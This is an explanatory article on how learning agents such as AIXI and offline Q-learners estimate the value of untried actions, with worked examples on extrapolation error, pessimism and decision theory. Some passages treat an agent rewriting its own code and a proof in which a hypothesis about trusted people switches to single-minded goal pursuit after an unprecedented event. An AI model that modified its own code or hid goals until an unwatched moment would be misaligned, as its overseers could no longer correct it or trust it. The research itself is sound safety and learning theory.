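# How learning agents estimate the value of actions they have not tried, and what this means for self-modification

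## The setting: an agent, its history and the actions it has not tried

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn to act in an unknown environment by trial and error, with a numerical reward as their only measure of success. Such an agent learns from its history, which consists of the actions it has taken and the observations and rewards that followed. To choose well, it must estimate the value of each available action, including any that are missing from its history. An untried action is one that the agent has never, or only very rarely, taken in circumstances like the present ones. Researchers in practical reinforcement learning, decision theory and the theory of universal artificial intelligence study how agents estimate the value of such actions and how wrong those estimates can be. The theory of universal artificial intelligence deals with idealised agents that can learn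 in any environment a computer could simulate.

An agent has three actions. It habitually takes action A, which gives a reward of 5 every time. Action B is available at every step, but the agent has rarely or never taken it and must estimate its reward. Action R rewrites the agent's own code. After a thousand steps of A, the agent can predict A's next reward with great confidence, but it may have no observations of B. In that case, its record would be the same whether B gave a reward of 10 or 0.

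R is the hardest case. If the agent takes B and gets nothing, it can usually go back to A with the same program and goals. After R, a different program may be making the choices, so the value of R depends on everything that program would do from then on. The record contains no examples of the new program's choices, because the old program produced all of it. R may also be permanent, since the new program may never restore the old one.

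### Actions, percepts and values

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes the standard formal model, in which an agent and its environment interact in a cycle. At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_t$. The history $h$ is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far. For a robot, the actions might be motor movements and data packets, the observations camera images, and the reward a score from a human supervisor. Much of the reinforcement learning literature assumes that the latest observation contains everything relevant to the next choice. The general theory drops this assumption, so the whole history may be relevant.

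A policy $\pi(a \mid h)$ gives the probability of each action after each history, and an environment $\nu(e \mid h, a)$ gives the probability of each percept after each history and action. The environment function is defined for every action, including those the agent never takes. Any complete hypothesis about the environment therefore includes a prediction for B, but the agent may not have grounds to believe that prediction.

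The value of a policy is the expected sum of future rewards when the agent follows it, with later rewards usually counting for less:

$$V_\nu^\pi(h) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \mid h\,\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts, and the factor $1-\gamma$ keeps the result on the scale of a single reward. Taking A forever thus has value 5. (Theorists usually confine rewards to the range from 0 to 1, but stretching or shifting the scale does not change which policy is best.)

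The value of an action is the same sum when the agent takes that action first and follows the policy afterwards. In the notation of Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, it is

$$Q_\nu^\pi(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,(1-\gamma)\,r_t + \gamma\,V_\nu^\pi(h a e_t)\,\right]$$

where the first term is the immediate payoff and the second is everything that comes later. Suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.9, that B pays 10, and that the agent returns to A afterwards. The value of B is then 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. For R the second term does nearly all the work. If the rewriting pays nothing in itself and the new code would earn 8 per step, R is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2; if the new code would earn nothing, R is worth 0. The formula evaluates the future under a given policy, and the policy is exactly what R changes.

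Researchers call histories and actions on-policy if the agent's own policy would produce them and off-policy if it would not. In the example, A is on-policy, and B and R are off-policy as long as the agent avoids them. Researchers also use the terms to classify learning algorithms. SARSA is on-policy because it learns the value of the policy it follows, while Q-learning is off-policy because it follows one policy and learns the value of another, typically the best one. Leike points out that off-policy knowledge matters even to an agent that never intends to leave its habit, because to be confident that the habit is best, the agent must correctly predict that the alternatives are worth less.

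### Learning by weighing hypotheses

A Bayesian agent starts with a list of candidate environments and gives each one a prior weight $w(\nu)$, a positive number that expresses how plausible the candidate is before any data arrive. The weights sum to 1. To predict the next percept the agent averages the candidates' predictions, each counted by its current weight:

$$\xi(e \mid h, a) = \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h)\,\nu(e \mid h, a)$$

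This average, $\xi$, is the mixture environment. When the percept arrives, the agent uses Bayes' rule to update each candidate's weight, multiplying it by the probability that the candidate assigned to the percept and dividing by the probability that the mixture assigned to it. A candidate's weight drops to zero if it assigned the percept zero probability, and only shrinks if it assigned a low one. *AIXIjs* (2017), which documents a software demonstration of such agents, presents this procedure as a generalisation of Karl Popper's scheme of conjecture and refutation.

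Three hypotheses about the example show how the arithmetic runs. Suppose that the agent takes A ten times and receives 5 each time.

| Hypothesis | A pays | B pays | Prior weight | Weight after the ten payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich B | always 5 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| Empty B | always 5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.666 |
| Unreliable A | 5 or 0, at even odds | 10 | 0.25 | 0.0003 |

After ten observations, the agent has almost ruled out Unreliable A, under which the observed run had a probability of only 1 in 1,024. Empty B is still exactly twice as probable as Rich B, as it was in the prior, and a million more payoffs from A would not change that ratio. The agent now expects about 3.3 from B, and nothing about that number shows that it comes almost entirely from the prior.

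A Bayes-optimal agent follows the policy with the highest value under the mixture, which is the weighted average of the policy's values under the candidates. If the agent cares only about the next payoff, it compares 5 with 3.3 and stays with A. A more patient agent also counts what it would learn from a trial. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, and leaving aside the tiny weight on Unreliable A, trying B has a value of 10 if Rich B is true, because the agent will then keep taking B. If Empty B is true, the agent forgoes one payoff and returns to A, for a value of 4.5. The weighted average is about 6.3, which is more than 5, so the agent tries B.

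That trial is exploration, which means taking an action to learn from it, or at random, even though another action has a higher estimated immediate reward. Bayes-optimal agents explore only when their own weights make exploration look worthwhile, and Leike stresses that this leaves much unexplored in large classes of environments. Random exploration doesn't need that calculation. Kim and Lee propose an agent that usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but with a small fixed probability picks uniformly among all actions. Suppose that probability is 3 per cent and the actions are A, B and R, where R rewrites the agent's own code. The agent will then try B about once in a hundred steps and rewrite its code about as often, so it matters whether self-modification is treated as an ordinary action.

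The calculation changes if B can lead into a trap, a situation with permanently low reward from which no later action escapes. Suppose that under Empty B a single use of B means zero reward forever. Trying B is now worth 10 with probability one third and nothing otherwise, an expected value of about 3.3, so even the patient agent never tries it. The agent's record and weights are the same as before, and only the consequence of being wrong has changed. Popular test environments tend to hide this problem. A lost Atari game restarts, as Leike observes, whereas a robot that drives off a cliff may be too damaged to learn from it. An agent therefore has to avoid some mistakes without ever having seen an example of them.

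### The universal prior and AIXI

A list of three hypotheses is arbitrary, and the true environment may well not be on it. The theory of universal artificial intelligence replaces the short list with every computable environment. The weights come from the universal prior, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work of the 1960s:

$$w(\nu) \approx 2^{-K(\nu)}$$

Here $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the environment $\nu$ on a fixed reference computer. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's starts out about a thousand times less probable. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, trace the prior to two old principles: Occam's razor, which is to prefer simpler hypotheses, and Epicurus's principle of multiple explanations, which is to keep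 every hypothesis that fits the observations. In keeping with the second principle, the prior gives every computable environment a positive weight.

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the agent that maximises expected reward under this prior. Its definition fits on one line:

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \, Q_\xi^*(h,a)$$

where $\xi$ is now the mixture over all computable environments and the asterisk means that the agent will also choose optimally at later steps. In plain words, AIXI considers every program that, when fed the agent's past actions, reproduces the percepts so far, and gives shorter programs more weight. It works out how much reward each possible plan would collect under each program, including how the plan should branch on future percepts, and averages the results. Then it takes the first action of the best plan, receives a percept, and starts again. *From AGI to ASI*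 (2026) summarises the sense in which this is optimal: AIXI maximises expected cumulative reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. It is a guarantee about an average, and it leaves room for poor performance in any particular environment, all the more so because the weights depend on the choice of reference computer and some choices make the agent behave very badly.

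No computer can run AIXI. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) called it "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm" and classed it as limit-computable, meaning that some program could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, but with no signal that it has settled. Leike later proved that exact AIXI is not limit-computable, although versions that come within any fixed margin of the best value are. He recommends reading AIXI as a description of what a very capable learner would do if the details of computation were set aside, rather than as a blueprint. This makes AIXI useful for the present question, because if an agent with unlimited computing power still misjudges an untried action, faster hardware will not fix the error.

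AIXI has a prior over environments. Its hypotheses take the agent's actions as inputs and predict only the percepts, so only percepts can change the hypotheses' weights. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines joint priors, which cover whole histories of actions and percepts. The hypotheses in a joint prior also predict the agent's own actions, so taking action B is evidence about which hypothesis is true.

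### Where action R fits in

Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating him. Nothing that happens in the game can overwrite the player. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls agents of this kind dualistic and contrasts them with embedded agents, which are made of the same sort of parts as their surroundings and can therefore change or damage themselves. A dualistic model can represent B but cannot properly represent R, because actions in the model affect the agent only through the percepts that come back.

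Self-modification is an action that changes either the agent's policy, the program it uses to choose later actions, or its utility function, the rule it uses to score outcomes. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) model this in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* by letting each action also select the policy or utility function for the next step. The change can be accidental, as in their example of a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its own computer.

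R replaces the agent's policy, which is a rule for what to do after every possible history. Ordinary learning changes the agent's behaviour but not its policy, so it does not count as self-modification. An agent that tries B, receives 10 and switches to B for good is still following its original policy, which always prescribed B after such a discovery. Everitt and colleagues make the same point about Q-learning and SARSA, whose preferred action in a given state changes as data come in while the overall rule stays the same.

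An agent can draw on three sources to estimate the value of B or R. First, it can generalise from other data, if it has reason to think that the same regularity governs both the actions it has taken and those it has not. If the table had included a hypothesis that B always yields twice as much as A, every reward from A would have given some information about B. Second, the prior determines whatever generalisation leaves open, as it did when it fixed the odds between Rich B and Empty B. The third source is a trial, the only one that supplies an observation of the action itself. Trying B means forgoing at least the 5 that A would have yielded, and possibly much more if there is a trap. With R, the program that receives the result may differ from the one that chose the trial.

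## What a record of past behaviour can and cannot tell

### Hypotheses that the record cannot separate

Rich B and Empty B kept their prior odds through every payoff from A because both hypotheses had predicted those payoffs equally well. For any two candidate environments $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{w(\nu_1 \mid h)}{w(\nu_2 \mid h)} = \frac{w(\nu_1)}{w(\nu_2)} \times \frac{\nu_1(h)}{\nu_2(h)}$$

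where $\nu(h)$ is the probability that a candidate assigns to the percepts in the history $h$, given the actions in it. If the two candidates agree about A and differ only about B, the last fraction equals 1 for every history that contains only A, and the prior odds remain.

Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.1 that B gives a reward of 10 and 0.9 that B gives 0. It then values B at 1. If it looks only one step ahead, it chooses A, which gives 5, and at the next step it compares the same numbers again. If B's reward is really 10, the agent gets 5 less than it could at every step and never sees evidence of this. An agent that plans to gain information might try B anyway, but its decision would still depend on the initial 0.1.

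A rich class of hypotheses contains many pairs that agree on the record so far but differ about what comes next. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) uses such pairs in a proof about a Bayesian program that learns to imitate trusted people. For every hypothesis about how these people act, the proof constructs a variant that makes identical predictions until some unprecedented event occurs, and from then on predicts single-minded pursuit of a given goal. The variant needs a longer program, so its prior weight is lower by a fixed factor. Until the event occurs, more data cannot lower its weight relative to the original any further. If the additional code takes 10 bits, the variant keeps at least 1/1,024 of the original's weight throughout that period.

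The event could equally be the agent's first use of B. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) builds such an environment for AIXI. This environment copies another exactly until the agent departs from a certain policy, so its weight stays constant while the agent follows that policy.

### What AIXI learns about its own policy

A long record does teach the agent what follows from its own habits. Leike proves this for any Bayesian agent whose list of candidates includes the true environment $\mu$ with a positive weight. If the policy $\pi$ produces the history $h_t$ in $\mu$, then with probability 1

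$$V_\xi^\pi(h_t) - V_\mu^\pi(h_t) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

The value the agent expects from its policy under the mixture $\xi$ approaches the policy's true value. The theorem therefore covers AIXI in every computable environment. Hutter had proved a weaker version in 2005.

The proof uses the fact that $\mu$ is one of the mixture's components, so the mixture assigns every sequence of percepts at least $w(\mu)$ times its true probability. Persistent forecasting errors would push the ratio of the mixture's probability to the true probability towards zero, below this bound. The forecasts of the policy's whole future must therefore eventually agree with the truth. The values must then agree too, because with rewards between 0 and 1, two values cannot differ by more than the total variation distance between the forecasts, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give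 to the same event.

Both values in the theorem carry the superscript $\pi$, so the theorem covers only the policy the agent follows. If that policy is to take A forever, the agent's estimate of the policy's value converges to 5, but the theorem guarantees nothing about its estimate for B. Leike points out that another policy may have a higher true value than the agent's own but a lower estimated value, in which case the agent doesn't follow it and doesn't discover the mistake. Leike and Hutter draw the same conclusion about AIXI, which learns the value of the actions it takes but generally not of those it doesn't take. An agent can therefore predict everything it will ever observe and still act badly.

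If the policy takes B rarely rather than never, the guarantee weakens in proportion, because total variation distance weights an error about an action by the probability that the policy takes it. If B has a probability of 1 in 100, a distance of 0.001 in the forecast for the next step allows a distance of 0.1 in the forecast of what follows B.

### Self-confirming beliefs

Game theorists have studied the same standstill among people. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) describes situations in which every player responds as well as possible to his beliefs about the others, and these beliefs are correct about the moves that actually occur but may be false about moves that never occur. A Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept, also requires correct beliefs at points in the game that play never reaches. The paper included a theorem giving conditions under which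 a self-confirming equilibrium produces the outcome of some Nash equilibrium, but *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium* (Kamada, 2010) disproved it with a counterexample.

The agent that always takes A and values B at 1 is a one-player case, with the environment as the opponent. *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) gives an example from economic policy. A government gains 2 from low unemployment and 1 from low inflation. Unemployment will be low whatever the government does, so it should choose low inflation and get 3. But suppose it believes low inflation would bring high unemployment. It then expects only 1 from low inflation, so it chooses high inflation, observes low unemployment as it predicted, and gets 2 for as long as it holds the belief.

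Fudenberg and Levine contrast this with the error that the economist Robert Lucas made famous. In his critique, a government estimates a relation under its old policy, wrongly assumes that it will hold under a new one, and adopts the new policy for that reason. The new policy may turn out badly, but its results refute the belief. A false belief that makes an action look bad produces no such evidence, because the agent never tries the action. Agents that always do what looks best therefore tend to correct their overestimates of untried actions but keep their underestimates.

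In simulations of both kinds of error, a player could stay with a familiar option or switch to a new one with uncertain payoffs. When the new option was better by 0.5 on average but the player expected it to be worse by 0.5, even a patient player, with a discount factor of 0.9, never tried it. When the new option was better by 0.2 and the player expected it to be worse by 0.2, the same patient player spent about half of the discounted time on it.

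Occasional trials don't always help, because they may take place in unrepresentative circumstances. In another of Fudenberg and Levine's models, two countries normally grant monopolies to a foreign investor, and each has a total welfare of 3. Now and then one country refuses, and the investor moves everything to the other. Economists who study the record find zero welfare where a country refused and about 3.3 where it granted a monopoly. If both countries refused, the investor would have nowhere else to go and each would have a welfare of 4, but the record contains no such case.

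Laboratory games suggest that people lose money by not knowing what untried actions would bring. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Fudenberg and Levine report that responders knowingly lost money by rejecting ungenerous offers, but that proposers lost three to five times as much because they did not know how responders would react to other offers.

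### Rare actions and sampling error

So far each action has paid a fixed amount, so that a single trial of B would have settled the question. Now let the payoffs vary at random around their averages with a standard deviation of 10, and let the agent take B once in a hundred steps. After $n$ trials of an action, the standard error of its average payoff, which is the typical distance between the observed average and the true one, is

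$$\text{standard error} = \frac{10}{\sqrt{n}}$$

In 10,000 steps the agent takes A about 9,900 times and B about 100 times. The standard error of the observed average is about 0.1 for A and 1 for B. The agent would need about a million steps at the same rate to estimate B as precisely as it now estimates A. If A truly averages 5 and B truly averages 6, the observed average for B still falls below that for A in about 16 per cent of 10,000-step records, and the agent ranks the two actions in the wrong order.

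Often the question is how a whole policy would have done, when a different policy produced the record. Importance weighting answers it by counting each payoff more heavily the more the new policy favours the action behind it. For a single decision repeated $n$ times, the estimate is

$$\hat{V}^\pi = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i)}{b(a_i)}\, r_i$$

where $b$ is the policy that produced the record and $\pi$ the policy under evaluation. To evaluate the policy that always takes B, the formula drops every payoff from A and gives each trial of B a weight of 1/0.01 = 100.

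The estimate is right on average because each trial of B is weighted to represent a hundred steps. But a single payoff from B that is 20 too low reduces the estimate by 0.2, while the same error in a payoff from A would change A's estimate by only 0.002. Chance variation in how often B is tried adds more noise. If B's true average payoff is 10, the standard error of the weighted estimate is about 1.4, compared with 1 for the plain average of B's payoffs.

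If the record contains no trial of B, the formula has nothing to weight. *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) states that no reweighting can reconstruct actions absent from the data. The weights also multiply over many successive decisions, which makes it far harder to estimate the value of an action like R, because that value depends on everything that follows.

### Why the best-looking action tends to disappoint

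An agent that takes the action with the highest estimate also tends to overestimate that action's value, even if each estimate is right on average, because the highest estimate is usually high partly by luck. If ten actions have the same true value, and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 1.54 on average. With a hundred actions, the excess is about 2.51.

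Estimates for rare actions have the largest standard errors, so they come out highest more often than they should. Suppose that besides A, which is worth 5, the agent has ten alternatives, each worth only 4 and each taken once in a hundred steps. A's standard error is still about 0.1, and each alternative's is 1. The highest of the ten alternatives' estimates averages 5.54 across records, and in about 82 per cent of records at least one alternative looks better than A.

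Overestimating an action's value does limited harm while the agent keeps acting. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, observe that an overestimate can act as useful exploration, because the agent tries the overrated action and the new data bring the estimate down. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of data and can collect no more, so it cannot correct the estimate this way. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, identify the two basic difficulties of offline reinforcement learning as limited coverage and the mismatch between the data and the policy being learned.

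### How Q-learning spreads an error

Some learning rules carry errors about untried actions over to actions the agent has tried many times. SARSA and Q-learning both keep a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$, where a state is a summary of the agent's present situation. After the agent takes $a$ in $s$, receives the reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, SARSA moves the old estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a target:

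$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[(1-\gamma)\,r + \gamma\,Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $a'$ is the action that the agent actually takes next. Q-learning replaces it with the action that has the highest estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[(1-\gamma)\,r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)\right]$$

(Textbooks usually leave out the factor $1-\gamma$.) The maximum makes Q-learning off-policy and lets an action the agent has never taken enter the calculation.

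Suppose a record contains only A, paying 5 each time, with a single state and $\gamma$ at 0.9. The table also needs a starting value for B, say 8. SARSA never uses B's value, because B never follows A in the record, and its estimate for A settles at 5. The target in Q-learning is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.7, so its estimate for A climbs to 7.7. Although the agent has a perfect record of A, it now overestimates A as well, while B remains at 8 and looks like the best choice. Only overestimates spread this way. If B had started at 1, it would not have set the maximum, and the estimate for A would have settled at 5.

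The error can spread to the estimates for states many steps earlier. If B is available in only one state, an overestimate of 3 there becomes 2.7 one step earlier and about 1 ten steps earlier.

Fujimoto and colleagues prove that Q-learning on a fixed batch of data converges to the optimal value function of a substitute environment, in which the observed frequencies are the true probabilities. There, any action absent from the batch ends the episode and gives its initial value estimate as the reward, so Q-learning treats an arbitrary number as a real reward. SARSA avoids this problem, but from such a batch it learns only the value of continuing to act as before.

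Most modern systems replace the table with a neural network, which computes an estimate for every action, tried or not. Training on A then also changes the estimate for B, because the network extrapolates from one to the other. Fujimoto and colleagues introduced the term extrapolation error for the mistakes that result when the learning target includes actions that are rare or missing in the data. If the data contain nothing similar to an action, its estimate can be arbitrarily wrong. These errors are not necessarily overestimates, but taking the maximum over actions favours the ones that are. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the maximum as dangerous in offline learning for this reason.

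### Experiments with fixed data

Fujimoto and colleagues tested the effect on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop. They used DDPG, an algorithm that trains one neural network to estimate the values of actions and a second to choose actions with high estimated values. They trained an offline agent in three conditions, each time on data it had not chosen.

In one condition, the data came from a complete training run of a million steps, with heavy random noise in the actions so that the offline agent would see varied behaviour. In another, a trained expert supplied a million steps of good behaviour. The third condition comes closest to a controlled comparison. One agent acted and learned as usual, while a second learned from the same stream of data with the same algorithm but had no influence on which actions were taken.

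The offline agent did markedly worse than the agent that supplied the data in all three experiments. When the two agents learned side by side, the offline agent fell behind in every trial. Both used the same data and algorithm, so the gap has to come from who chose the actions. When the acting agent overrated an action, it soon took that action and found out, but the offline agent's overestimates went uncorrected. Even with expert data, the offline agent soon came to prefer actions that the expert had never taken, and its value estimates grew without limit.

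The result probably does not depend on Hopper's actions being continuous, which means that nearly every precise movement is, strictly speaking, untried. A follow-up, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), used Atari games, where the player chooses from a short list of moves, and data from a single policy. The standard algorithms still performed worse than the policy that had generated the data.

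Fujimoto and colleagues proposed batch-constrained Q-learning as a remedy. A generative model learns which actions are typical of the data and generates similar ones. The agent makes small adjustments to these and picks the one with the highest estimated value. In every task, this agent matched or outperformed the policy that produced the data. They also proved that, in finite environments without randomness, estimates from a batch are free of extrapolation error for every possible reward function only if the policy keeps to actions in the batch.

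Recent work still starts from the same problem. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes how estimates for poorly represented actions enter the learning target and spread, and *SMAC* (2026) calls errors in value estimation the main problem that offline methods try to overcome. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) finds that the errors are hardest to control outside the convex hull of the recorded actions, which is the set of all their weighted averages. No data constrain the network there, and if its estimates rise in even one direction, the highest estimate may be for an action far from any in the record. Layer normalisation, a common technique for stabilising neural networks, can fail to prevent this.

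### Pessimistic estimates and their price

Instead of restricting the agent to familiar actions, a designer can lower the estimates for unfamiliar ones. The simplest rule replaces the average payoff of an action with

$$L(a) = \text{average payoff} - c \times \text{standard error}$$

where $c$ sets the degree of caution. The agent then takes the action with the highest $L$. Suppose that $c$ is 2 and that after 10,000 steps B looks better than A.

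| Action | Trials | Average payoff | Standard error | Pessimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,900 | 5.0 | 0.1 | 4.8 |
| B | 100 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| R | 0 | none | none | lowest possible payoff |

An agent that went by the averages would switch to B, but the pessimistic agent stays with A. In the earlier case of ten rare alternatives, each worth 4, pessimism cuts the chance of choosing one of them from about 82 to about 2.5 per cent.

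*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) gives a short proof of what this caution achieves. Let $m(a)$ be the true average of an action, $a^*$ the best action and $\hat{a}$ the one that the agent picks. Assume that every $L(a)$ really does lie below $m(a)$, which holds with high probability if $c$ is large enough. Then

$$m(a^*) - m(\hat{a}) \;\le\; m(a^*) - L(\hat{a}) \;\le\; m(a^*) - L(a^*)$$

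The first step holds because $L(\hat{a})$ is below $m(\hat{a})$, and the second because the agent picked the action with the highest $L$. The loss is therefore at most the gap between the best action's true average and the pessimistic estimate for that action. This bound doesn't depend on how well the record covers the other actions, whereas an agent that chooses by estimated averages can be misled by an error about any of them. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) extends the guarantee from average payoffs to measures of risk.

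The guarantee is more useful the more often the best action occurs in the record. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* measures this with a coverage coefficient, which in the simple case is one divided by the action's probability in the data. It is about 1 for A, 100 for B and infinite for R. The possible error grows with the square root of the ratio of the coefficient to the number of steps. For B this gives 10 × √(100/10,000) = 1, the standard error from before. If the best action is missing from the record, the bound is useless for it, but the same proof works with any other action in its place. So a pessimistic agent can expect to do nearly as well as the best action that its record covers well.

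When actions have long-term consequences, the penalty must be part of the learning target, so that an unsupported estimate for B cannot raise the estimate for A. Pessimistic value iteration subtracts a measure of uncertainty at every update. Reliable standard errors are hard to obtain with neural networks. Conservative Q-learning, which *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes up, directly penalises high estimates for actions outside the data. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead computes the learning target using actions whose estimates are less uncertain. The theory is strongest for problems with finitely many states and actions. For these, Chen and colleagues report that methods which first estimate a model of the environment reach the best possible accuracy even with scarce data, while standard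 forms of Q-learning sometimes do not.

Pessimism makes the agent forgo good actions along with bad ones. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a pessimistic policy avoids poorly covered regions even where the true value may be high. If B truly averages 6 and the agent has tried it 100 times, the pessimistic agent recognises it as better than A in only about a fifth of all records. The agent assigns the lowest possible payoff to an action it has never tried, so it never chooses that action while any familiar one looks better.

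An agent that keeps acting on such estimates makes the imbalance permanent. Each use of A shrinks its standard error, and after a million steps A's pessimistic estimate is about 4.98. B's stays at 4.5 because the agent has stopped trying it. The agent gets stuck in the same way as with the prior of 0.1 and 0.9, although here its best guess may be that B is better.

Avoiding untried actions entirely may be stricter than necessary. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites evidence that going a limited amount beyond the data can improve results if the method controls this properly, for example by blending recorded actions with slightly different ones in the learning target. This works when the record contains actions similar to the new one, but an agent that has never changed its own code has no recorded actions similar to R.

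## When the agent's own action counts as evidence

### Why the agent took B in the past

A long record of B can still give a wrong estimate if the agent took B only in unusual circumstances. Say that B pays 10 in normal operation, but that a hardware fault occasionally makes the agent take B and also ruins whatever it does next, for a total payoff of −100. If malfunctions caused a share $p$ of the Bs in the record, the average payoff of B is

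$$(1-p)\times 10 + p\times(-100) = 10 - 110p$$

A yields 5, so B looks better than A only if $p$ is below 5/110, or 1/22. For that, exploration must have caused B more than 21 times as often as malfunction did.

Suppose a malfunction makes the agent take B once in 10,000 steps. If the agent also tries B at random once in 100 steps, it records about a hundred trials for every malfunction, and its estimate for B is 8.9. If it tries B only once in 1,000 steps, it records about ten trials for every malfunction, and the estimate is 0. The hardware and the payoffs are the same in both cases, and a healthy agent that decided to take B would get 10. If the agent explores less and less while malfunctions continue at the same rate, its estimate falls towards −100.

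This is a selection effect, because the times the agent took B are not a fair sample of the times it could have. More data would reduce the sampling error for a rarely taken action, but it doesn't correct this bias. After taking B a million times, the agent would have a very precise average of 0, which would still be the wrong estimate for a deliberate choice of B.

Selection can also make an action look better than it is. If the agent took B only when a reliable signal showed that B would turn out well, the record overstates how well B turns out at other times. An online essay, *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*, objects to a similar inference, in which an agent judges a choice to be good because it was right in the circumstances where the agent can imagine making it. For R, all the evidence may come from selected cases. An agent that has never chosen to rewrite its code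 may still have seen its code change through accidents like the rover's collision with a rock. All its evidence about such changes then comes from damage, which corresponds to $p = 1$.

### Cosmic rays and forced trials

Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that makes this mistake without any record. The agent is confident that it almost always takes the left path. It believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and much else would go wrong. It therefore expects bad results from going right and goes left, without considering what is on the right-hand path.

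The example is an argument against the common proposal that an agent can reason properly about its other actions as long as it is slightly uncertain what it will do. The uncertainty gives every action a positive probability, so each has an expected payoff. But that payoff may reflect what happens when a fault causes the agent to take the action.

A more promising remedy is to make the agent actually take each action at random occasionally. In the malfunction example, this works once the trials outnumber the malfunctions by more than 21 to 1. Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent must not be able to predict the trials. Otherwise it could treat them as a separate situation and apply nothing it learns from them to its ordinary choices.

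Garrabrant expands on this in the comments on *Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018), an online version of the same discussion. He argues that if an agent assigns a small probability to an action it never takes, the uncertainty is unjustified and makes matters worse. An agent is much better off with a private source of randomness that affects nothing except the agent's choice. When that randomness selects B, the selection is unrelated to faults or anything else that might influence the payoff, so the results show what B causes.

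Even so, a random trial shows only what happens when the agent takes an action unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an applicant for a security guard job. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the applicant's source code, and wants someone who would not steal even if they could get away with it. A random theft might go well for the applicant, because the interviewer could not predict it or would not think a single anomaly worth punishing. But if the applicant is disposed to steal, the interviewer will see this and be much less willing to trust the applicant. An estimate based on random trials would therefore be badly wrong about a policy of stealing, even if it were accurate for a rare, accidental theft.

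### Evidential and causal estimates

Decision theorists have two main ways to calculate an action's value when the agent is part of the world it reasons about. In evidential decision theory, the value depends on the outcomes the agent should expect on learning that it has taken the action, while in causal decision theory it depends on the outcomes the action would bring about. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) extends both theories from single decisions to agents that act repeatedly.

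Their model includes a hidden state $s$, which the agent cannot observe and which may influence both its actions and its percepts. In the example, $s$ is the condition of the hardware. The agent's model of the world, $P$, assigns probabilities to hidden states, to percepts and to the agent's own actions. The value of an action after a history $h$ is

$$V^\pi(ha) = \sum_e P(e \mid \dots)\left[u(e) + V^\pi(hae)\right]$$

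where $u(e)$ is the utility of the percept $e$, and the agent adds up utilities until the end of a fixed lifetime instead of discounting them. The theories differ only in what replaces the dots:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{action-evidential:}\quad & P(e \mid h,a) = \sum_s P(s \mid h,a)\,P(e \mid s,h,a)\\
\text{policy-evidential:}\quad & P(e \mid h,a,\pi) = \sum_s P(s \mid h,a,\pi)\,P(e \mid s,h,a,\pi)\\
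\text{causal:}\quad & P(e \mid h,\mathrm{do}(a)) = \sum_s P(s \mid h)\,P(e \mid s,h,a)
\end{aligned}$$

The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that an outside intervention sets the action to $a$, regardless of what would normally determine it. The action changes the probability of the hidden state in the first formula but not in the third.

For the agent that tries B once in 1,000 steps and malfunctions once in 10,000, the probability of a malfunction given that it takes B is about 1/11, so the evidential value of B is about 0. The causal calculation uses the overall probability of a malfunction, 1/10,000, and gives 10 − 110/10,000, or about 9.99. The evidential agent therefore stays with A, while the causal agent switches to B.

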